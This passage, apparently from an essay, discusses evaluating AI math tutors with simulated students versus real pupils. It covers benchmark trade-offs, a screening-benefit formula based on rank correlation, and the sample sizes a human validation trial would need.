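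This reveals a fault that many benchmarks miss. A tutor that never gives away answers does well on a leakage test, and one that always offers support may rate well for helpfulness, but here both are wrong about half the time. Models told only to tutor well tended to help too much and seldom pushed pupils to think harder. Explaining the trade-off in the prompt raised every score.

The original human tutors did what was called for in 46% of the scaffolding moments and 18% of the rigour moments. These scores are lower than they would be over whole lessons, because the teachers deliberately chose moments where the tutoring could have gone better. A model that scores higher on these moments therefore isn't necessarily a better tutor than a person.

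The pupils' mistakes and confusion before each moment are real, which removes much of the doubt about simulated students. But the right move is the one most teachers favored, and the score, like those in the AI Teacher Test, doesn't measure whether the pupil would have learned more from that move.

### The case for model students

Model students are still useful for work that would be slow, unfair or impossible with people, such as repeating a test many times after hundreds of lessons, or replaying a conversation without one of the teacher's messages. A bad tutor also harms nobody when its students are models. In PedagogicalRL, the tutor that gave away the most answers was identified before any child had used it.

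Even an imperfect ranking can save effort. Suppose a developer has twelve versions of a tutor, and their true effects on pupils vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. If *r* is the correlation between the versions' scores with a model student and their effects on pupils, choosing the version with the best model score gives pupils an expected benefit of about

$$1.63 \times 3 \times r$$

points over a version picked at random. (The best of twelve normally distributed scores is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean.) With a correlation of 0.5, the benefit is about 2.4 points for very little money. With a correlation of zero, the screening is useless, and with a negative one it selects worse tutors.

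To find *r*, researchers would need to rank the same teachers with both model students and human students, using the same material and the same kind of test. The small human trial by Pruthi and colleagues came close, but it found no clear differences between methods of explanation, so it produced no human ranking to compare with the ranking from model students.

The main difficulty is the number of people needed. If every pupil answered one question, researchers would need about 1,450 pupils per tutor to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 61% and 66%, which is as large as the one between human tutors and LearnLM. They would need fewer pupils if each answered several questions. They would also need more than a few tutors, because two unrelated rankings of three tutors agree completely one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five tutors.

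Researchers have tested versions of LearnLM with both model and human students, which allows a rough comparison. Among the PedagogicalRL tutors, LearnLM 2.0 Flash came last on student gain but first on rated teaching quality, and a developer who screened by gain would have dropped it. With pupils on Eedi, a LearnLM tutor did at least as well as experienced human tutors, so in this case the rating was the better guide.

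However, LearnLM was the only AI tutor in the Eedi trial, so the trial can't show how AI tutors would rank with human pupils. A tutor with a high gain in PedagogicalRL might have done even better. Human supervision also helped LearnLM. Until someone measures the correlation between model students' gains and pupils' gains, it seems safer to use model students to reject tutors that leak answers or teach false mathematics than to reject those with small gains.

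Tutoring companies may be best placed to measure whether model students rank tutors in the same order as human students do. Khan Academy already records whether a student who has just had help from its tutor, Khanmigo, solves the next problem on the same skill without help. If the company randomly assigned students to different versions of Khanmigo, it could use these records to rank the versions. It could then test the same versions with a model student on the same pairs of problems and compare the two rankings. The human ranking should count every student assigned to a version, including those who never write to the tutor, because a version that few students use may still look good if only its users are counted.
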